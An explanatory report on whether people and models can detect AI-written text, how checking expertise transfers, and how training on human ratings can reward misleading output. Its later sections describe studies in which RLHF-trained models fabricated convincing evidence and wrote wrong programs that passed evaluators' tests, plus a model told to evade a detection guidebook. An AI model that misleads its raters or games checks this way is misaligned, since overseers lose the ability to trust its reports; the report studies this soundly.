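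Newer models have not made the task easier for people without special experience. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not distinguish the output of six model families from human writing. Research experience alone doesn't seem to help much. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction did not do significantly better than chance on abstracts.

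### Readers who write with AI

Russell and colleagues looked for the best human readers instead of typical ones. They ran five rounds of 60 articles, 300 in all. Half the articles in each round came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers did not see the titles, because matching titles would have revealed the pairs.

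Four readers in the first round had never used AI for writing. They flagged 57% of the machine-written articles but also about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Two of them wrote for a living, so professional writing experience was not enough to recognise machine-written prose.

Another five readers, mostly editors, proofreaders and writers, used chatbots for writing tasks every day or every week. They caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written ones, which gives a d′ of 3.3. Only these five took part in the later rounds, where the machine-written articles came from other models or from prompts designed to make detection harder.

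| Source of the machine-written articles | Average hit rate | Average false alarm rate | Errors by majority vote (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, with each sentence paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-pro, with instructions to avoid known signs of AI | 74% | 7% | 0 |

The majority vote of the five was wrong on one of the 300 articles, a machine-written one judged to be human. Of the automatic detectors Russell and colleagues tried, only Pangram, a commercial program, did about as well.

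These readers were exceptional even among frequent users. One had stood out in a pilot study, and Russell and colleagues looked for others by giving ten people with similar backgrounds a test of five difficult articles. Five passed, and four of those went on to judge at least 90% of the first round correctly, which was the condition for staying in the study. The 92.7% is therefore partly a result of selection. Most of the readers did just as well in the later rounds, which weren't used for selection, so their skill was real. But half of the ten candidates failed the short test, so using AI for writing doesn't guarantee the skill.

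Experienced readers can also do well in other languages. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people who studied or worked with language models, each in their native language. They were right 87.6% of the time across nine languages. Most of the tests were easier than Russell's, because the reader saw a human text and a machine-written one side by side and only had to say which was which. Even so, accuracy was close to 50% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia texts, perhaps because models have learned from so much of Wikipedia that they imitate it well. It was also about 50% on single Arabic-dialect tweets, which are too short to contain many clues.

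### Fancy words and perfect grammar

Russell and colleagues asked their readers to explain every decision. The two groups often noticed the same features but interpreted them differently.

| Feature | Inexperienced readers | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Any "fancy" word suggests a machine | Particular overused words, such as "testament" and "delve", suggest a machine |
| Grammar | Correct grammar suggests a person | Correct grammar suggests a machine, and small slips suggest a person |
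| Tone | A neutral tone suggests a machine | A relentlessly positive tone suggests a machine |

A cue is useful only if it is more common in one kind of text than in the other. Unusual words in general are a poor cue because magazine journalists like them too, so a reader who flags every fancy word will wrongly flag many human articles. One frequent user even took "chunky" and "musky", in an article about food, as signs of a human writer. "Delve" is a better cue because models of that period used it far more often than people did. It is still not proof, and when the frequent users wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because its author had used such a word.

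The inexperienced readers' belief about grammar caused them to miss machine-written text instead, because they expected people to write more correctly than machines. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, while people leave in sentence fragments, stray dashes and the occasional error. A mistake is therefore some evidence of a human writer, but perfect grammar is much weaker evidence of a machine, since a good copy editor also removes mistakes.

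Vocabulary came up in 53% of the frequent users' explanations and sentence structure in 36%. These users looked for lists of exactly three items, constructions like "not only … but also", and neat, hopeful endings. They also noticed when every person quoted in an article spoke in the same polished style as the article itself. Journalists tend to repeat "says", whereas models varied it with "notes" and "explains".

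### When a good cue stops working

One of the five frequent users, a copy editor who used ChatGPT daily, caught between 87% and 100% of the machine-written articles in the first three rounds. With the newer model o1-pro, this reader caught only 5 of 30 (16.7%). In the last round the reader caught none, calling 59 of the 60 articles human and flagging only one as machine-written, which a person had written.

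The copy editor had come to treat informality as a sign of a human author. Contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" had been rare in the earlier models' articles, but o1-pro used them freely. Two-thirds of the copy editor's explanations in the fourth round mentioned formality, compared with none in the second and third. Nobody told the readers which answers were wrong, so the copy editor could not find out that the cue had failed.

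The majority vote stayed accurate because the other four relied on different cues. One noticed that the models often reused the same names for invented people; an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles. Another judged whether quotations sounded natural, and a third whether the details served a purpose. If all five had learned the same list of warning signs, they might well have failed together.

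Russell and colleagues tested whether a model could use such a list to avoid detection. They paid the readers to write down their clues, compiled these into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone using it. This put the model in the forger's position in the rivalry that Grafton describes, with the critic's rules available in advance. Apart from the copy editor, the readers still caught 87% to 100% of these articles. The model had avoided many of the listed signs but kept others, such as giving people's titles ("Dr.", "Prof.") much more often than journalists do.

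### Models as detectors

A person who reads ten articles an hour cannot screen a website's daily posts, but software can. Some detectors, such as Pangram, are models trained for this task. A simpler method is to show a general-purpose model the text and ask who wrote it, but this method worked badly until recently.

*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as detectors. Average accuracy rose from 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 93.7% for models from 2026. The oldest models labelled nearly every text as human, so they missed most machine-written texts. Models from the generation in between often made the opposite mistake and flagged human texts as machine-written. Most of the newest models had low rates of both errors. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own writing than other models' writing.

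By November 2026 the best general-purpose models had caught up with the trained detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 36,427 documents from 24 existing datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught about 97% of the texts that were entirely machine-written. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly told human from machine writing only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

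Many of the human texts were old enough for the models to have seen them in training, so Desai and colleagues also tested news articles published after the models' release. Gemini flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram considered human. Nobody could verify who wrote these articles, so some of the flagged ones may have been machine-written. If 2% of texts were machine-written, more than 99% of Gemini's flags would be right at the lower false alarm rate, but only about 80% at the 0.5% rate.

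Desai and colleagues also asked the models to judge separately who wrote the prose and who supplied the ideas (the claims, events and structure). The leading models did worst on prose when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text, labelling the prose correctly about 77–83% of the time, compared with 96–99% when a model had done everything.

Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The datasets count a text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, and in one of them the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 15 words in a text of average length. The detecting models had to estimate what share of the prose came from AI, and their answer counted as "AI" only if that estimate was at least half. A model that correctly estimated 2% would therefore be marked wrong. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only if the editing reaches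 a minimum amount, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these texts. Whether AI wrote a mixed text may have no yes-or-no answer, and a university or journal has to decide how much editing it cares about before it can count errors.

The models can also rely on evidence that a writer controls. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as a sign that the text predated language models. When it used this argument on human texts that a model had rewritten, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35%. A date in a document shows only when the document claims to be from, and that claim can be false, as it was in the forged Donation of Constantine.

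### Who wrote it and whether it is true

None of these results shows that a reader can find a false statement. A machine-written text may be entirely accurate. People wrote the Donation and the false drug trials that Carlisle examined, so even a perfect detector of machine-written prose would not have flagged them.

The two early tests with research abstracts illustrate the difference. In Casal and Kessler's test, ChatGPT's abstracts summarised real research, whereas in Gao and colleagues' test it had no results to report and made them up. A perfect detector of machine-written prose would flag both sets equally. The invented patient numbers were plausible, large for high blood pressure and small for rarer diseases, as in real research. Someone who knew that ChatGPT had written these abstracts could conclude that the results were invented only if they also knew that it had been given just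 a title and a journal.

Someone who oversees an AI system already knows a machine wrote every answer. Stock phrases would help this person identify errors only if they were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and none of these studies tested that.

Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers judged articles on many subjects and seldom relied on it. Of the cues readers used, quotations come closest to helping detect both machine authorship and fabrication. The prompts asked for quotations from experts, but the models could not interview anyone. Readers could often tell that the speakers sounded alike, but this doesn't establish whether a named scientist ever said the words. o1-pro tended to use the names of real people, so searching for a speaker's name would usually have turned up a real person.

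Specific detail can be misleading. Wang and colleagues' readers associated concrete names, numbers and places with human authors, and Yuan and colleagues found that such detail could make models mistake machine-written text for human writing. But a fabricator can supply names and numbers as easily as an honest writer can. Desai and colleagues had models write news articles. According to the detecting models' explanations, OpenAI's GPT models left gaps in the evidence open, while Google's Gemini models invented named sources and quotations. A reader who trusts detail would probably trust the article with the invented sources more.

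## How detection skill is acquired and how far it transfers

Research on expertise suggests why regular contact with chatbots helped readers recognise machine-written prose more than credentials did, and which detection skills will help people who check AI output.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts misjudge things, while Gary Klein had studied people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders. When they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Both think skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although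 at first they couldn't explain how.

Such skill develops only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert can learn them through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Sick babies, for example, show early signs that nurses can learn to recognize. Share prices don't provide such cues, because traders would already have acted on any public information that reliably predicted a price. Practice at predicting them therefore doesn't help.

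Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. A forensic examiner can face a milder version of this. If a court convicts a man of forging a will because the examiner said he forged it, the conviction is not independent evidence that the examiner was right.

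Experts can't judge from their own confidence whether they have real skill. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality. Fluent fabrications are often consistent, so they can make a reader confident for the wrong reason.

### Who finds out about their mistakes

Kahneman and Klein do not discuss the four kinds of checker in this table, so the entries are inferences from their two conditions.

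| Checker | Are there valid cues? | Who learns of a mistake, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting examiner | Yes, though skilled forgers leave fewer | The examiner, after a test with known answers; in casework, often nobody |
| Philologist | Yes, where many dated texts survive | Usually other scholars, sometimes centuries later |
| Peer reviewer | Yes for visible faults, few for consistent inventions | Readers or investigators, perhaps years later |
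| Frequent AI user | Yes, until a new model writes differently | The user, at once, for text they requested themselves |

Philologists who read many securely dated texts get good feedback on dating words, because they can guess when a word came into use and then look it up. Judging whether a disputed letter is forged is a related but different task, and they may never learn the answer. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being expert at some of a profession's tasks but not others, and they consider it normal. Auditors, for instance, may be expert with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud.

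Peer reviewers are probably the worst placed to learn detection. A journal may send them the other reviewers' opinions, but these show only whether the reviewers agreed. A reviewer who approves an invented trial won't learn of the mistake unless someone exposes it.

People who often use chatbots know that the drafts they request are AI-written, so each draft serves as a labelled example of AI text. Someone who reads 20 such drafts a week sees about 1,000 examples a year. But the labels cover only authorship, so a user who never checks the statements in the drafts gets no practice at recognising false ones.

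### Examiners outside their own field

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, tested how far one kind of detection skill transfers. They recruited 93 novices and 85 forensic examiners who specialised in faces, fingerprints or firearms. Everyone compared 40 pairs each of faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases (which carry marks from the gun that fired them) and unfamiliar printed shapes, and judged whether each pair came from the same source. Half the pairs in each task did.

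The first table gives average sensitivity (d′).

| Task | Examiners in their own field | Other examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| Fingerprints | 2.91 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Cartridge cases | 3.39 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
| Unfamiliar shapes | – | 2.29 (all examiners) | 1.41 |

The second gives the effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is a different measure from d′. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

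| Task | Own field v. novices | Own field v. other examiners | Other examiners v. novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Fingerprints | 4.13 | 1.83 | 1.78 |
| Cartridge cases | 1.27 | 0.54 | 1.05 |
| Unfamiliar shapes | – | – | 1.34 (all examiners) |

Examiners did best in their own field, but those from other fields still had about half the specialists' advantage over novices on faces and fingerprints, and almost four-fifths of it on cartridge cases.

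Growns and colleagues had preregistered different analyses, committing to them before they collected data. They had planned to recruit 50 examiners from each discipline but found only 13 for faces, 42 for fingerprints and 30 for firearms. For each task, they therefore combined all the examiners from other fields into one group, and they called the analysis exploratory. The specialists' lead over other examiners was barely statistically significant for faces and cartridge cases, so it may not hold up in a larger study. The evidence for their lead on fingerprints is much stronger.

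Examiners as a group did well outside their field, but those who scored highest within it did not tend to score highest outside it (the correlation was −0.09). A laboratory therefore couldn't expect its best fingerprint examiner to excel at faces too. However, training may bring examiners to a similar level in their own field, leaving too little variation for a correlation to show up, so the evidence that the two skills are unrelated is weak.

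The study also does not show that forensic training produced the wider skill. In *Match me if you can*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) gave similar tasks to 124 untrained people and found that those who did well on one tended to do well on the others. A single factor explained 42% of the variation across four comparison tasks and a motivation questionnaire, and the questionnaire contributed almost nothing to that factor. People who are already good at these comparisons may be more likely to become examiners.

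The transfer was also between very similar tasks. In all four, participants judged whether two pictures had the same source, not whether a statement was true.

### Where experts look

Even within a field, experts' advantage can depend on what they are looking for. *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (Robson, Tangen and Searston, 2021) compared 44 fingerprint examiners with 44 novices of similar age and education as they searched for a small fragment within a larger print. Some fragments showed features that people in an earlier study had considered useful for telling prints apart, such as a point where ridges diverge. Others showed plain ridges or smudges.

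On a score that combined speed and accuracy, examiners averaged 1.04 for the useful fragments and novices averaged 0.16. For the less useful fragments, the two groups did not differ significantly (−0.68 for examiners, −0.52 for novices). Scrambling the rest of the print also eliminated the examiners' advantage on average, although they still found useful fragments more efficiently than novices did.

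But in a second experiment, where the same people had to spot a difference between two otherwise identical prints, examiners did better whether or not the altered feature was useful, as long as the prints were not scrambled. Examiners may therefore neglect uninformative areas when they search for something specific, but not when they compare whole prints. Examiners with more years of experience did not do better in either experiment.

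An expert reviewer may look first where human authors usually go wrong. This saves time with human work, but a language model can make mistakes where a person rarely would, such as in the title of a book the author claims to have read.

### When almost everything is correct

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it matters in jobs such as breast screening, where three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

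*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) tested 224 people, about half of them forensic science students. Each compared 100 pairs of fingerprints and learned after every answer whether it was right. Half the pairs matched for some participants, and 90% matched for the others. Accepting a non-matching pair as a match is called a "false alarm" in the paper but a miss in this report.

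| | 50% of pairs match | 90% of pairs match |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs accepted (misses) | 45% | 70% |
| Matching pairs rejected (false alarms) | 29% | 13% |
| Approximate d′ | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Sensitivity did not change significantly, but participants had lowered their threshold for saying "match". The students were slightly better than novices at telling the pairs apart, but the rarity of non-matches affected them just as much. The students were not practising examiners, and only half had any fingerprint training, so the experiment doesn't settle how professionals would behave.

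The shift in threshold was reasonable if all errors are equally bad. With the first group's error rates, someone judging 90 matching and 10 non-matching pairs would make about 31 mistakes. With the second group's rates, the total falls to about 19, but accepted non-matches rise from 4.5 to 7. Reviewers who try to be right as often as possible will therefore tend to let more of the rare errors through, which is the wrong tradeoff when a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

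Anyone who checks mostly correct AI output is in this position. Suppose a company improves its system so that 10% of answers are wrong instead of 50%. If its reviewers behaved like the people in this experiment, they would approve 7 wrong answers per 100 reviewed instead of 22.5, but they would miss 70% of the errors instead of 45%. Rare errors also give reviewers less practice. If 2% of answers are wrong, a reviewer sees about one error in every 50 answers and may never learn that it was an error.

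Less thorough searching is another cause, besides a changed threshold. When targets are rare, people who search X-rays of baggage examine fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A reviewer of AI output might similarly open fewer of the cited sources. Telling that reviewer to be more suspicious would not help with an error in a source they never opened.

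The effect is hard to remove. Slowing people down, warning them and letting them correct their answers have largely failed. In the fingerprint experiment, making participants rate the similarity of five areas of each pair did not help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, of which only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. These bursts also increased false alarms.

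Growns and colleagues suggest using blind tests to add more non-matching prints to casework. Planting errors among AI answers to measure how many reviewers miss could similarly increase the share of errors they see. But checking the planted errors would take up reviewers' time, and seeing more errors might make them more suspicious and lead them to reject more correct answers.

### Lie detection and the limits of practice

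Police officers, judges and job interviewers assess other people's honesty as part of their job, but seldom find out whether they were right. An officer who believes a liar may let him go and never learn that he lied.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. These judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. The average d′ was only 0.24.

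Professional experience made little or no difference to how well people detected lies. In 19 studies, professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the professionals scored 0.025 standard deviations lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparisons across the wider literature suggest that professionals believe people somewhat less often, but this suspicion did not make them better at telling lies from truths.

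*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concludes that people detect lies poorly mainly because good cues are scarce. Poor feedback is therefore not the whole explanation. Liars tend to give fewer details than honest people, for example, but the correlation is only about 0.2. People already use this cue, and in general their judgements follow the valid cues fairly closely, even though they often name the wrong ones when asked. Lie detection thus meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, so it is a poor test of how much feedback matters by itself.

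A better test would supply feedback in a setting where good cues exist. Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015) tried this in *Producing deception detection expertise*, combining a regular environment with deliberate practice and accurate feedback. They concluded that people may be able to become expert at detecting lies under these conditions, but noted that feedback in real investigations is often wrong or incomplete.

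Telling people about a good cue may not be enough to improve their judgments of honesty. Honest accounts tend to contain more complications. In *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications*, Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2024) trained about half of 87 participants to look for complications in transcripts. The trained participants looked for them more often, but they did not identify them accurately and judged honesty no better than untrained participants. The training may have been too short. Still, a reviewer given a list of warning signs for AI errors may also need practice with labelled examples.

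Practice without good feedback can also make people more confident. Experienced police officers are more confident than new recruits when judging whether someone is lying, and they believe more strongly in stereotypical signs of deception, according to *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*.

Some results are more favourable to the police. The Psychologist describes a study in which experienced officers watched clips of real suspects and judged 72% correctly, although on average they thought they had done no better than chance. Bond and DePaulo think occasional scores of around 70% are most likely random variation, since such tests tend to include few statements. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes another objection, from Timothy Levine's team, that most experiments make people watch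 passively, while a real interrogator can ask questions that draw out the truth. If they are right, the skill lies in getting more evidence rather than in reading faces.

### What may carry over to AI output

None of these studies tested whether forensic examiners, philologists or other experienced detectors are better than other people at finding errors in AI output, so we can only infer from their results which skills would help.

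Verification habits seem most likely to transfer. Searching a catalogue or asking for the original records works the same way whether a person or a model invented the item. But experts don't always apply these habits to new material, and historians tended not to when they judged unfamiliar websites. Reviewers may therefore need to learn what counts as an independent record for each kind of AI output.

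Willingness to abstain could also carry over. Handwriting examiners can report "no conclusion", and Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist answering questions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein associate this restraint with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so it may depend as much on the job as on the person. A reviewer who can click only "approve" or "reject" cannot abstain, however willing they are.

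Skill at comparing pictures seems less useful, because checking a summary against its source means comparing their content. Knowledge of how common particular features are is also unlikely to transfer. According to *Match me if you can*, document examiners have more of this knowledge than novices do, but only within their own field.

Cues tied to one kind of forger, such as the shaky line of an imitated signature, should transfer worst. Even cues learned from one model can fail with the next, as happened to a copy editor who used informal language as a cue. Reviewers who rely on such cues need new examples with known answers whenever the model changes.

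## When AI output is trained to win approval

A reader's cues can stop working when a new model writes differently, as happened to the copy editor who relied on informal language. Training can also work against checkers more systematically, because developers commonly train models on people's ratings. This favours any answer the raters like, including wrong ones whose errors they can't see.

### From ratings to a reward

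Developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, people judge a set of the model's responses, for example by choosing the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every response would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

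Whether a response is true affects its score in these steps only if raters notice. Suppose two answers to a legal question each cite a court case, and one of the cases does not exist. A rater who looks up neither case will prefer the answer that reads better, and the reward model will learn to give such answers higher scores.

Let Q be an answer's true quality and R its rated quality. The gap G is the amount by which raters overrate the answer:

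$$R = Q + G$$

Training looks for answers with a high R, which can come from a high Q or a high G. If Q and G vary independently among the answers a model might give, and both follow bell curves, the average share of a gain in R that comes from the gap is

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_G^2}$$

where σ_Q and σ_G are the standard deviations of Q and G. If they are equal, half of the apparent improvement is an illusion. If the task is so hard that the model can't find better answers, σ_Q is close to zero and almost all of the improvement is an illusion. A rater who gives every answer an extra star does no harm, because this raises all scores equally. The harm comes from overrating some answers more than others.

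Individual ratings can be very unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between pairs of texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Random errors like these largely cancel out over many ratings, but a preference that most raters share does not. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias towards flattery in the ratings skews the reward and then changes the model's behaviour.

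### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

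For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a general one trained on the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website and a task-specific one trained on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they had too few ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

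| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Misses before and after | All evaluator errors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the evaluators' total error rate rose each time. Greater trust alone would not explain this, because more trusting evaluators would also have approved more of the correct answers, offsetting many of the extra misses. The error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance, on the questions with the task-specific reward.

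Before training, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one example of what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated evidence, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quotations full of statistics. The evaluator agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

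Evaluators wrote three to five tests per program, and wrong programs from the trained model could pass them all, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also more tangled, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. They spent slightly longer on these programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds compared with 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain why they missed the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

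The study covered two tasks and used models that were small even at the time. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability or test the effect of giving them more time.

### The missing stories

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports a more serious problem, which is that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were never given the passages at all, so they couldn't be used to check whether an answer was correct. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly. In the blog post's rerun of the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

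The blog post describes a corrected version of the experiment with the general reward model. This version gave both models the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%.

The missing text explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. When the researchers kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. It did not fall as the reward rose, though it had in their rerun of the original. Wen argued in defence that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. According to the blog post, however, those judges had other sources of information.

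The blog post's criticism makes the original experiment poor evidence about training in which the reward can reflect the truth. The researchers accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had truncated about a third of the problems. The original result may still apply to people who approve a summary without opening its source, since they have no more information than those reward models had.

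*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate support. After training on ratings, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect score, a 48% increase, but four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including vague qualifiers and true statements chosen to give a false impression. On a test of political neutrality, the four kinds increased by about 4% to 10%. These figures measure the model's language, not how many people it misled. Wen's experiment and the corrected version used models from 2024 or earlier, so neither settles how the models of late 2026 behave.

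### Why confident prose persuades

People tend to believe statements that are easy to process. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people simple claims, such as that a town was in a particular country, in colours that were easy or hard to read. Participants were somewhat more likely to judge a claim true when it was easy to read. Such effects matter most when readers don't know the answer and so most need a way to check it.

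Confident wording has a similar effect on people who rate AI output. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the 1,500 answers for overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a subset themselves.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more when the answers were assertive. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious answers contained more errors. Rated quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this doesn't show which caused which. The researchers had designed the experiment, so their error counts were not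 blind or independent.

In another part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. Raters can see a refusal at a glance, but they have to look up facts to find an error. A model trained on such ratings would therefore score higher by inventing an answer than by declining, much as a model does on the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

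### A model compared with a forger

| | Human forger | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants to deceive, so an investigator can look for a motive | Needs no intent |
| Period and hand | Has the habits of one time and one body | Has learned from texts of many periods and leaves no pen strokes |
| Knowledge | Usually knows a few subjects well | Covers many fields, but is weaker on obscure facts |
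| Volume | Limited by the forger's working hours | Can fill hundreds of papers in one release |
| Access | Usually hides or is dead | Can often answer again, and its owner can keep records |

The forgers Grafton describes were exposed by traces of their own period. A model's writing doesn't come from a single period, but it does have habits, and *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds them even in proofs. Style reveals who wrote a proof, though, not whether it is valid. Training on approval can also teach a model something like the skill that let calligraphers deceive handwriting examiners. Unlike the calligraphers, the model learns this skill from the people who judge its output.

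In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than any forger could have produced. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and that about half were unverified at release. The next day, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of them because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Few fields have enough specialists to read that much work quickly.

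On the other hand, a checker can ask AI the same question several times. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for a dissertation title, the answers conflicted, which is a warning sign that a single forged letter cannot provide. A model can also redo faulty work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* describes 26 proofs of propositions from Euclid in which experts had confirmed an error. The model produced an acceptable proof in all 26 cases when it was given the proposition, the results it could cite and a summary of the error to avoid.

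However, somebody had to find those errors first. Asking the model again is also a weak check when it repeats its earlier answer, as it did for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. Reviewers can use logs of a model's searches and calculations to check whether it opened a source, but only if they have access to those logs.

### Specialists in their own field

Expertise should help most when the errors are in the content. But according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a mathematical paper can read well and still contain a basic flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

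*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of specialists doing this work. The organisers gave four AI systems ten research problems with no published solutions, and 30 mathematicians refereed the 39 resulting submissions. At least two specialists in the relevant field read each one. The organisers judged 17 of the 39 correct or in need of only minor revisions.

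The referees often found routine steps worked out in great detail and the hardest step glossed over. On one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper exists but contains no such theorem, and the invented theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove. On another, it cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, a technical distinction on which the whole proof depended. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate that error.

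Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). The referees met for two intensive days, while an ordinary review of a proof takes half a year or more. Nobody can calculate their miss rate, because their verdicts were the standard of correctness. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test set from these submissions by dropping the most error-prone system and keeping only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of about 29, which hints at how hard the grading was, although some of the disagreements may have been only about how serious a flaw was.

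Developers also misjudge their own systems' proofs. After an earlier round of the same project in February 2026, OpenAI at first thought its attempt at one problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians analysed it. Scientific American described most submissions in that round as very convincing nonsense.

Medical studies can measure actual miss rates because researchers can plant the errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. Together these figures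 imply that only about 20 doctors took part, so the true miss rate could be quite different.

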